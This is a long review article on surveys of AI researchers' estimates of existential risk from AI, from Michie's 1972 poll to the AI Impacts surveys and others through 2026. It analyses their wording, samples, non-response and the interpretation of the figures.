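# What surveys of AI researchers show about their views of existential risk, 1972 to 2026

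## What were AI researchers asked before 2015, and what did they answer?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. The worry is almost as old as the field. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design even smarter machines, and that people would need to invent nothing else if they could keep it under control. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace the idea from there to present-day research on AI safety. Since 1972 a few people have asked AI researchers for their views on the risk. Two Oxford philosophers, Müller and Bostrom (2016), made the largest such effort before 2015 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The research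 project AI Impacts began a series of larger surveys in 2016.

These surveys bear on a dispute about whether AI researchers spent decades dismissing the risk. In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger (2023) complained that many researchers at the time downplayed a danger that Alan Turing had warned of. A 2009 report gives that complaint some support. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had brought together a panel of leading researchers. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about runaway machine intelligence and about any large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested outreach to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. In later lecture slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside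 AI and that the panel had found them "too alarmist".

*The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) uses archives to give a different account. It shows that John McCarthy and other founders of the field met in 1972 to discuss the social implications of their work and listed risks, including loss of control, but put off acting on them. Neither ten men at a conference nor a hand-picked panel can represent a whole discipline, so it helps to look at surveys, though these have been disputed too. According to *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a rejoinder in MIT Technology Review, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni attacked Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for relying on surveys, then polled researchers himself and argued that his results refuted Bostrom's.

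### What the main question measures

Most of the surveys are about a hypothetical machine of roughly human ability, which Müller and Bostrom named "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Definitions vary, but theirs is a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". They told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". AI Impacts later used a question of the same form. Both questions are called the long-run impact question here.

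The answer is a conditional probability. It is the chance of catastrophe given that HLMI arrives, and a respondent's estimate of the actual risk takes another step:

risk from AI = P(HLMI) × P(extremely bad, given HLMI) + any risk from lesser AI

The question asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, so researchers who saw the same overall risk could give very different answers. Suppose one researcher thinks HLMI has a 5% chance of ever existing, but a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. Another thinks HLMI has a 95% chance of existing and a 2% chance of then ending in catastrophe. Ignoring any risk from less capable AI, both put the overall risk at about 2%, but one would answer 40% and the other 2%. Tom Ziemke, one of the respondents, objected that the question forced "non-believers" to assume HLMI, and asked whether this would not make the answers very hard to interpret.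 The organisers published his comment in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*.

A few statistical terms recur. The median is the middle answer and the mean is the average. If five people answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 5% and 94%, the median is 1% but the mean is 20%, because one high answer can pull the mean far above most of the others. The response rate is the share of the people contacted who took the survey. A low rate matters when those who answer hold different views from those who don't, which is called non-response bias. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance. AI Impacts looks for framing effects by randomly giving respondents different wordings, according to its *FAQ*. Nobody did this in the polls before 2015.

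### The polls of 1972 to 2012

Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, wrote the earliest of these questionnaires for the 1972 meeting that Powell describes. He gave participants one copy for the first day and another for the last. In February 1973 he published results in *Nature* from 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, but gave almost no details of his method. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves open whether he ran the poll at all, but he very probably did, since Powell identifies the questionnaire as the one Michie had used at the meeting.

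One item concerned the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". The result is hard to interpret more precisely because Michie did not report how many of the 67 answered this item. He also attached no probabilities to the words, and "takeover" could mean anything from extinction to a gradual dependence on computers.

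Respondents to the same poll also estimated how many years it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. One chose 10 years, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50. (Müller and Bostrom print these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, which makes more sense as a count of people.) About seven in ten thus expected human-level machines to be at least 50 years away. Unless the answers to the two questions were related in a very unusual way, some of these respondents also thought the risk of takeover was substantial, even though they considered it distant.

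The next poll that people often cite in this connection was about when machines would match human intelligence, not about risk. It took place at AI@50, a conference that Dartmouth College held in July 2006 to celebrate the 1956 summer project there that launched the field, and to consider where AI was going (Moor, 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). Participants voted on multiple-choice questions, including one on the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 votes, 41% were for "never" and another 41% for more than 50 years.

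These answers show strong scepticism about timing. None of the conference questions that Müller and Bostrom reprint concerned harm, and someone who answered "more than 50 years" could hold any opinion about what happens afterwards. A vote for "never" comes closer to a view on risk, since a complete artificial mind that is never built can't be dangerous. But a machine could do most human jobs, or a great deal of damage, without simulating every aspect of human intelligence.

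The wording probably also raised the number of "never" answers. On the same day, only 14% chose "never" when asked about understanding the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought by machine. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser, cited in AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, suggested that some voters took "every other aspect" to include consciousness. He also thought that many of the voters were college students. Müller, who was there, remembers a mixture of surviving participants of the 1956 project, other prominent researchers, graduate students on US defence funding, and a few theoreticians.

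Three small polls then covered the consequences of AI again. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 participants at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-like ability. Participants estimated how likely a "negative-to-humanity" outcome would be once a machine could pass for a human in conversation. A "negative" outcome could be much less severe than extinction. They answered separately for a machine built by an open-source project, by the US military and by a private company. Their answers varied greatly, and four people put the probability above 60% in all three cases.

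For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms at a conference on machine intelligence, a response rate of about 41%. They used nearly the same five outcomes that Müller and Bostrom would adopt a year later. The probabilities were concentrated at the two ends of the scale. Many respondents gave high probabilities to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad", rather than dividing into optimists and pessimists. Fewer than half worked in AI, robotics, computer science or engineering, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the group was self-selected.

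Alexander Kruel got a very different reaction when he interviewed 37 experts in 2011 and 2012. He asked how probable human extinction was as a result of "badly done" AI, by which he meant a self-modifying AGI that nobody had proved to be safe. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reproduces an arbitrary selection of the replies. Pat Hayes answered zero and called the idea "ludicrous". Tim Finin said 0.001, Brandon Rohrer less than 1%, and Peter Gacs near 1%. Most of the interviewees seem to have found extinction implausible, and their dismissals are firm because the question assumed that such an AI would exist. But a question about extinction alone misses views like Michael Dyer's. He considered it certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought extinction would depend on whether "our robot masters" chose to keep some people around.

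### Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13

These polls had mostly reached one room each. Müller and Bostrom invited four groups, between November 2012 and May 2013, which makes it possible to compare them:

- PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller had organised. Most did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily.
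- AGI: participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence in December 2012. The two authors organised one of these and hosted the other.
- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all of them published researchers.
- TOP100: the hundred most-cited living authors in AI according to Microsoft Academic Search, older and more senior than the average academic.

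They received 170 responses to 549 invitations, counting anyone in two groups once in each. The table shows each group's mean probability for each outcome, in per cent.

| Group | Responses | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
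| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts see a chance of "about one in three" that superintelligence, meaning machines far beyond human ability, turns out bad or extremely bad for humanity. That figure adds the 13% for "on balance bad" to the 18% for "extremely bad", and only the 18% concerns existential catastrophe. "On balance bad" could mean something much less severe. One respondent, for instance, imagined a few super-rich owners of the technology and a majority who make do with very little. The question respondents saw was also about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), not superintelligence. This difference matters because the most-cited authors gave a median probability of only 50% that machines would greatly surpass humans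 in most professions within 30 years of HLMI.

A bigger problem with the 18% is that it depends on who was surveyed. Weighted by number of responses, the average for "extremely bad" was about 7% among the 55 respondents from the Greek association and the most-cited authors, and about 22% among the 115 from the two sets of conference-goers. The pooled figure is closer to 22% because two-thirds of the responses came from the conferences. If every group had responded at the same rate and kept the same average, the pooled figure would be about 12%. None of these figures can be taken as the view of AI researchers in general, since nobody sampled the field as a whole.

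Müller and Bostrom describe the contrast as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but by their own account the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. Those participants differed from the other groups in their commitment to general AI as a goal, and they gave high probabilities to both extremes, much as Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents had done. The four groups disagreed about the probability of catastrophe but gave fairly similar probabilities to "on balance bad", from 12% to 17%.

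The 8% from the most-cited authors is the number in the table most relevant to whether the field dismissed the risk, but it does not show how many of these researchers did. Müller and Bostrom report medians for their questions about dates, but only means for the outcomes. A mean of 8% across 29 people could come from 29 researchers who each gave the risk a non-trivial 8%. It could also come from two who were certain of catastrophe, one who gave it 32%, and 26 who dismissed it by answering zero.

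Ziemke's objection matters less than it might seem for the people who replied, because few of them were convinced that HLMI would never arrive. Respondents were also asked when HLMI would become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, assuming no major disruption to science, and could answer "never". Only two chose "never" for 10%, seven for 50%, and 28 (16.5%) for 90%. The other five-sixths expected HLMI to become at least 90% likely eventually, so multiplying by P(HLMI) lowers their estimates by at most a tenth. Doubt may have been slightly more common than this suggests, because 17.8% of respondents had ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in an earlier question.

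Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote the 1972 critique of AI *What Computers Can't Do* and a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, refused to take part. He told the organisers that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time", and that talk of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of AI's failures. J. Mark Bishop, who did respond, suspected that the sample was too confident that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would come, unless it drew on a broad range of engineers who actually worked in AI.

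To test whether non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three replied. The two most-cited authors expected HLMI earlier than their group's mean and median, and the one PT-AI participant expected it earlier than the mean but later than the median. Müller and Bostrom cautioned that the sample was small, but concluded that they had found no support for the idea that non-respondents expected HLMI later.

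Three late replies don't show how the 25 people who ignored even a personal appeal would have answered. The paper also compared only the dates the three gave, and did not report their answers on catastrophe. The lowest possible mean for all hundred most-cited authors is about 2.3%, compared with 8% among those who replied. That assumes all 71 who stayed silent would have put "extremely bad" at zero, which would also make the median zero.

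## How have the answers changed since 2016?

Müller and Bostrom had surveyed people at a few conferences, members of a national society and a list of well-known researchers. In 2016 AI Impacts contacted a much broader group, the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. These conferences accept technical papers regardless of their authors' views on the long-term future of AI. In 2019 Baobao Zhang, a co-author of the 2016 survey, and her colleagues surveyed authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, along with some people who had already answered in 2016. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, and in 2023 it added authors from three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR.

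All four surveys included the long-run impact question. The last three columns of the table give the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, for which AI Impacts gave human extinction as its example. AI Impacts' definition of HLMI is also more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says that HLMI exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

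| Survey | Fielded | Published | Venues | Took part (response rate) | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 2018 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 (21%) | 5% | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 524 (17%) | 2% | – | – |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 2022, in a journal 2025 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 (17%) | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2024, in a journal 2025 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 9% | 38% |

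The participant numbers are for each survey as a whole, and fewer people answered each question. In 2023, for example, 1,714 of the 2,778 participants gave dates for HLMI.

In each of these surveys, at least half of respondents put the probability of catastrophe at 1% or more, assuming HLMI arrives. We can't tell whether the same was true of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, because only the mean of their answers is available.

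### A steady median and a falling mean

The AI Impacts median was 5% in all three surveys, although respondents in 2023 were clearly less worried than those in 2022. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so many answers can change without changing the median. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%, just short of the majority that would have raised the median to at least 10%. In 2023, about 38% did.

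The difference is clearer in the mean, which fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. It fell partly because fewer people gave high answers, but the high answers were probably also lower. If the people who answered below 10% averaged 2% in both years, the others must have averaged about 27% in 2022 and about 20% in 2023.

The reason for the ten-point fall is unclear. Chance is unlikely to explain a change that large in samples of this size. New wording is also an unlikely cause, since almost all of the questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Adding four venues doesn't explain the fall either, because researchers who published there held similar opinions to those who published at NeurIPS and ICML.

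The remaining explanations are that researchers changed their opinions or that a different mix of authors chose to reply. The two surveys were 16 months apart, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, and two widely publicised open letters warned about the dangers of AI. The publicity could have made some researchers more sceptical of the warnings, and it could also have changed who thought a survey about the future of AI was worth answering. The survey results can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because the two surveys used different samples of authors.

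The median probability given to an "extremely good" outcome also fell, from 20% in 2016 to 10% by 2023, while the median for catastrophe did not change. Respondents seem to have become less optimistic without coming to see catastrophe as more likely. The medians can't show where the lost probability went, because medians for the five outcomes don't have to add up to 100%.

Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents in 2023 still thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents were therefore optimists who did not dismiss the risk of something like extinction. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Sandberg and Bostrom had found the same pattern among their 35 respondents in 2011.

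### Why did Zhang and colleagues get a lower figure?

The median of 2% in the 2019 survey is less than half of what AI Impacts found before and after it. The 2019 survey sampled authors from the same two conferences as the 2022 survey, and about the same share replied. Its respondents also expected human-level machines at about the same time, with a 50% chance by 2060, so longer timelines don't explain the lower figure.

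One difference between the surveys is how capable the machines had to be. Zhang and colleagues asked the newly contacted authors about *human-level* machine intelligence, defined as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts required machines to be better and cheaper at every task. A researcher who worries mainly about machines far beyond human ability has less reason to fear the weaker kind. But Müller and Bostrom's definition was weaker still, and two of their four groups gave much higher answers than any group of conference authors has, so a weaker definition does not reliably lead to a lower estimate of the danger, at least across such different groups.

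The other questions in the 2019 survey may also have affected the answers. Many were about trust in institutions and the governance of AI, and earlier questions can influence answers to later ones. Researchers may also have been less worried in 2019, in which case the median would have had to fall after 2016 and recover by 2022.

The gap may also be smaller than it looks. If 51% of one group and 49% of another answered 2% or less, and everyone else answered 5% or more, the medians could be 2% and 5% even though the groups hardly differed. Comparing the full spread of answers would show whether something like this happened. The medians alone don't show whether the cause was the definition, the questionnaire, the year or a handful of people.

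### The language researchers' survey of 2022

In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% of respondents agreed.

The headline of Improve the News' *Survey* said that 36% of researchers "fear" such a catastrophe, which is stronger than what they had agreed to. People can find an event plausible and still think it very unlikely. Some of the other 64% may have put the probability at 1% or 2% and considered that too low to be plausible. The result therefore doesn't show what share of researchers gave the risk a non-trivial probability.

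It also covers different events from the long-run impact question. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and humanity could still recover, so the threshold is lower than extinction. On the other hand, the catastrophe had to happen this century, and respondents were not told to assume that HLMI would exist. The 36% is close to the 38% of conference authors who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance in 2023, but this is probably a coincidence. The survey adds evidence that a sizeable minority took the possibility of an AI disaster seriously without being asked to assume human-level machines.

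### What did move

Two other answers in the AI Impacts surveys changed far more than the median for catastrophe.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Want AI safety research to have more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of two versions of the question about when HLMI would arrive. Half estimated the chance of HLMI within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The researchers fitted a curve of probability over time to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. The date at which the average curve reached 50% moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

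The dates depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, people asked how likely HLMI was by certain years put the 50% point 34 years away, while people asked when it would reach certain probabilities put it only 17 years away. AI Impacts also asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for this was 2116, nearly seventy years after the date for HLMI, even though doing every occupation sounds almost the same as doing every task. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the difference.

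The change in forecasts between 2022 and 2023 is more reliable than either year's forecast date. Even the version of the question that produced later dates in 2023 gave a shorter wait for general AI than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The forecast date for full automation also moved 48 years earlier. Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, respondents expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, and the average shift was one year.

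The median probability of catastrophe didn't rise even though the expected arrival of HLMI moved much closer. The long-run impact question assumes that HLMI will exist, so the arrival date matters only if a respondent thinks that an earlier arrival is more dangerous, for instance because it leaves less time to prepare. Many respondents evidently didn't think so, or had other reasons for reassurance. Their estimates of the risk over the next few decades could still have gone up, because the same 5% chance of catastrophe would come from a machine expected in 2047 rather than 2060.

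Support for safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast HLMI date hardly changed, and by only two points in the following year, when the date changed a great deal. Fear of imminent human-level machines therefore doesn't explain the rise very well, and the medians suggest that growing fear of extinction doesn't either. AI Impacts asked about research to minimise the potential risks of AI, which can include much more ordinary harms. In 2023 more than half of respondents thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about each of six scenarios, among them false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. Respondents could want more safety research for any of these reasons without considering extinction.

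Respondents also judged priority relative to the level of safety research at the time, which was considerably higher in 2023 than in 2016. A researcher who wanted the same amount in both years would have been less likely to ask for more in 2023, so the rise from 49% to 70% probably understates how much the field's support for safety research grew.

### Newer surveys, and the question of pace

Researchers at University College London surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers around the world in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw them as roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. These results fit the optimism of the 2023 conference authors and are equally compatible with a non-trivial probability of catastrophe. Only 3% named existential risks when asked what worried them most about AI. That question measures priorities, and a researcher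 who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about disinformation because it is already happening.

In 2023 AI Impacts asked a question closer to policy, about which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. According to The Decoder, about 35% preferred slower progress and 27% the current pace, which leaves about 38% for faster progress. Few respondents chose "much slower", and about three times as many (15.6%) chose "much faster".

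*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed in autumn 2026 favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. That is at least 15 points above the 35% of 2023, but the difference does not necessarily show that support for a slowdown rose by that much in three years.

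The two figures are about different things, however. The 2023 question was about AI progress in general, which includes the respondents' own work. Frontier systems come from a few companies, and an academic could easily want those companies to slow down while hoping that medical imaging research speeds up. "Slowing or stopping" also combines a mild position with a radical one, so a majority for the combined option could include very few people who want a halt.

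The answer options also affect the results. In 2023, AI Impacts could have made everyone choose between faster and slower progress, without offering the current pace as an option. If two-thirds of the 27% who were content with the current pace had then chosen slower, support for slower progress would have been 53%, without anyone changing their mind. The choice of researchers could have an equally large effect. A sample with many safety researchers would probably lean towards a slowdown, and one drawn from companies that build frontier systems might lean either way. Opinion may well have shifted since 2023, but to measure any shift, a new survey should ask the same kind of authors the same question.

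AI Impacts has run at least one more survey, in 2024, that could help show how the answers have changed. In the forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), a reader asked for anything more recent than the 2023 results. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. They were still unreleased that October, when the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Kauk (2026) still used the 2023 answers as the benchmark for human experts' views in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

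## Do the numbers show what researchers believe?

Critics have objected to the questions and the sample in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and some doubt that the numbers respondents gave express beliefs at all. A survey can be a poor forecast of what AI will do and still be good evidence of what researchers think, so an objection to one use may not apply to the other.

### How much does the wording matter?

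Everyone who took the 2023 survey received the long-run impact question. AI Impacts also gave each person one of three direct extinction questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in cause and period, according to the results published by Grace and colleagues.

| Cause in the question | Period | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
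|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | No limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | No limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

(Grace and colleagues sometimes describe the last column as the share who gave *more* than 10%. It must include people who answered exactly 10%, because otherwise the median for the second question would be above 10%.)

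The second question produced the highest numbers, although it covered only extinction caused by losing control of AI. AI could also cause extinction in other ways, for example if someone used an AI that works exactly as intended to design a virus. The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it, yet its median was twice as high. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual respondent was inconsistent. But chance is unlikely to explain the difference in groups of this size, and the much smaller groups of 2022 gave the same two medians.

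A likely reason is that naming a mechanism makes a catastrophe easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have mistakenly thought the question was about how likely extinction would be *if* humans could not control advanced AI.

The format of the question also seems to affect the answers. The mean for "extremely bad" on the long-run impact question was 9%, well below the mean for any of the direct questions. This is odd, because respondents to the long-run question had to assume HLMI, which should, if anything, raise the estimate. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes probably made them think harder about the other four. Some may also have considered permanent disempowerment less than "extremely bad".

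The largest framing effect in the data concerns dates. The forecast date for automating all occupations was nearly seventy years later than the date for automating all tasks in 2023, and more than sixty years later in all three AI Impacts surveys. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have considered physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines would be feasible. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two questions and gets a 50% chance by 2073. An analyst can therefore get 2047, 2073 or 2116 from the same survey, depending on how they treat the two questions.

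By comparison, the medians for extinction are fairly stable. The difference between a 5% and a 10% risk matters to a forecaster, but someone who gives either figure isn't dismissing the risk. The spread of answers also suggests that most respondents didn't dismiss it. The middle half of the answers to the first question covered 19 percentage points. People like round numbers, so the range was probably 1% to 20%, which would mean that about three-quarters of respondents gave the risk a non-trivial probability. With the 100-year limit, the middle half covered 19.9 points, which suggests a range of 0.1% to 20% and a slightly smaller share of respondents who gave a non-trivial probability.

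Wording can also lower a result. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, some respondents objected that a comparison with "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) concludes that the 36% who agreed underestimates the share who were seriously concerned about negative impacts. That is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that more than 36% were worried about a catastrophe on that scale.

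A related weakness, which Katja Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ of October 2025, is that the direct questions combine extinction with severe disempowerment. Nobody knows how respondents divided their 5% between the two. Some respondents wrote in about risks other than extinction, and Grace suspects that the share for literal extinction may be low. Headlines saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstate what respondents said.

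### Who replied, and who didn't?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was one of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built. He argued that almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

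His point about HLMI applies to the long-run impact question but not to the direct extinction questions, which don't assume HLMI will exist and still produced medians of 5% and 10%. His refusal to take part is a bigger problem than his argument, because if researchers who find the premise silly stay away, as Dreyfus did in 2012, the remaining answers will make the field look more worried than it is.

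How much could this matter? About 15% of the people contacted took the survey, and 58% of those gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%:

15% × 58% ≈ 8.7% of everyone contacted

For half of everyone contacted to hold that view, the other 85% would have to supply the rest:

(50% − 8.7%) ÷ 85% ≈ 49% of non-respondents

The median for the whole group would be at least 5% only if non-respondents were almost as concerned as respondents. If the share of people who gave at least 5% were ten points lower among non-respondents, the median would fall below 5%. With no assumption about non-respondents, that share could be anywhere from 9% to 94% for the whole group.

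The claim that half the field gives the risk at least 1% is less sensitive to non-response. If three-quarters of respondents gave at least 1%, the claim would hold even if only about 46% of non-respondents did, almost thirty points fewer.

Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that a large difference between respondents and non-respondents is implausible. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people could not have decided whether to take part based on their views on extinction. Around 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have left because the extinction questions annoyed them. This argument is weaker for 2022, when Grace and colleagues recorded that only 73% finished. A high completion rate also doesn't account for people who never started, and the invitation did name the organisers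 and link to their earlier surveys.

Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5% to the direct questions. As she accepts, people who care deeply about AI risk are probably more likely to reply, but the median would be the same without them. This addresses an excess of worried respondents but not a shortage of committed sceptics like Dietterich, who have thought about the issue a great deal and would be missing from both groups.

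There is a little evidence on how common such refusals are. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Twelve used it, and two of them said they feared consequences of this kind of research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Grace says this could suggest that about 10% of non-respondents decline because of their opinions, though she considers even that unlikely.

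If she is right about the 10%, if all of these people would have answered below 5%, and if the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, then 53% of everyone contacted would give "extremely bad" at least 5%. If the share is two in twelve instead of 10%, that figure drops to just under half. Twelve replies are far too few to determine which share is right, but this small difference would be enough to move the median below 5%.

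Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also ignored the invitation, because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She guessed correctly in Scientific American that the respondents would be more junior than the field. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. But 59% of the highly cited respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5% or more, almost the same as the 58% overall. The share was 48% among respondents with at least 20 years in their field.

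Some critics suspect that funding influences AI Impacts' surveys, since the group has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder, and that much of the money went on paying respondents to reduce bias. In 2022 she tried invitations with different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic effect on the response rate, but this was not a careful experiment.

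Paying respondents more could help test for non-response bias. A commenter on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* proposed offering $100 each to a random sample of perhaps 4,000 researchers, instead of $50 to everyone. Grace has also suggested paying some people much more. If the answers stayed the same as the response rate rose, non-response bias would be a much less likely explanation for the 5%.

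### Does 5% mean 5%?

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully. They can hardly have done so, because AI Impacts estimated that the median respondent took 16 minutes to complete the entire survey. A researcher who thinks extinction is unlikely but can't rule it out still has to enter a number, and may enter 5% to mean "unlikely".

An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and her co-authors discuss, makes this worry more serious. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how Karger's team asked. The low estimates came from people who had first seen examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers reacted as strongly, an estimate of 5% would fall to roughly one in 20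 million.

Grace responds to this objection in the last part of the AI Impacts FAQ. She argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% and who felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would choose 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers were confused attempts to write a tiny number too. She adds that, as far as she knows, only one study has found the effect, and that the lower answers would not necessarily be more reliable.

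These points are stronger evidence against the idea that people rounded up a tiny probability than against the idea that they had no probability in mind at all. Someone who writes 5% to mean "unlikely" might have written 0.1% in response to a different prompt. Grace also says that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. This hardly affects the median, but it weakens the estimate that three-quarters of respondents gave at least 1%, because some who wrote 1% may have meant far less.

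She also argues that people who think about AI risk for a long time will probably come across comparisons with lightning strikes and other rare events, so if such comparisons produced lasting changes, these people should give lower estimates. In fact, Grace and colleagues found a median of 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject, against 5% among those who had thought little. But as they acknowledge, people may think about a risk a lot because it already worries them. AI Impacts already assigns wordings at random, so it could easily test the effect of these comparisons directly by showing the lightning example to half of the researchers in its next survey.

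### Why did only 3% name existential risk?

The University College London survey asked respondents an open question about the "one thing" that most worried them about AI, without suggesting answers or asking for a number. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,718 replies by hand into about fifty categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, and existential risk was sixteenth with 3.4%. Adding the replies about alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment brings the total to at most 12%.

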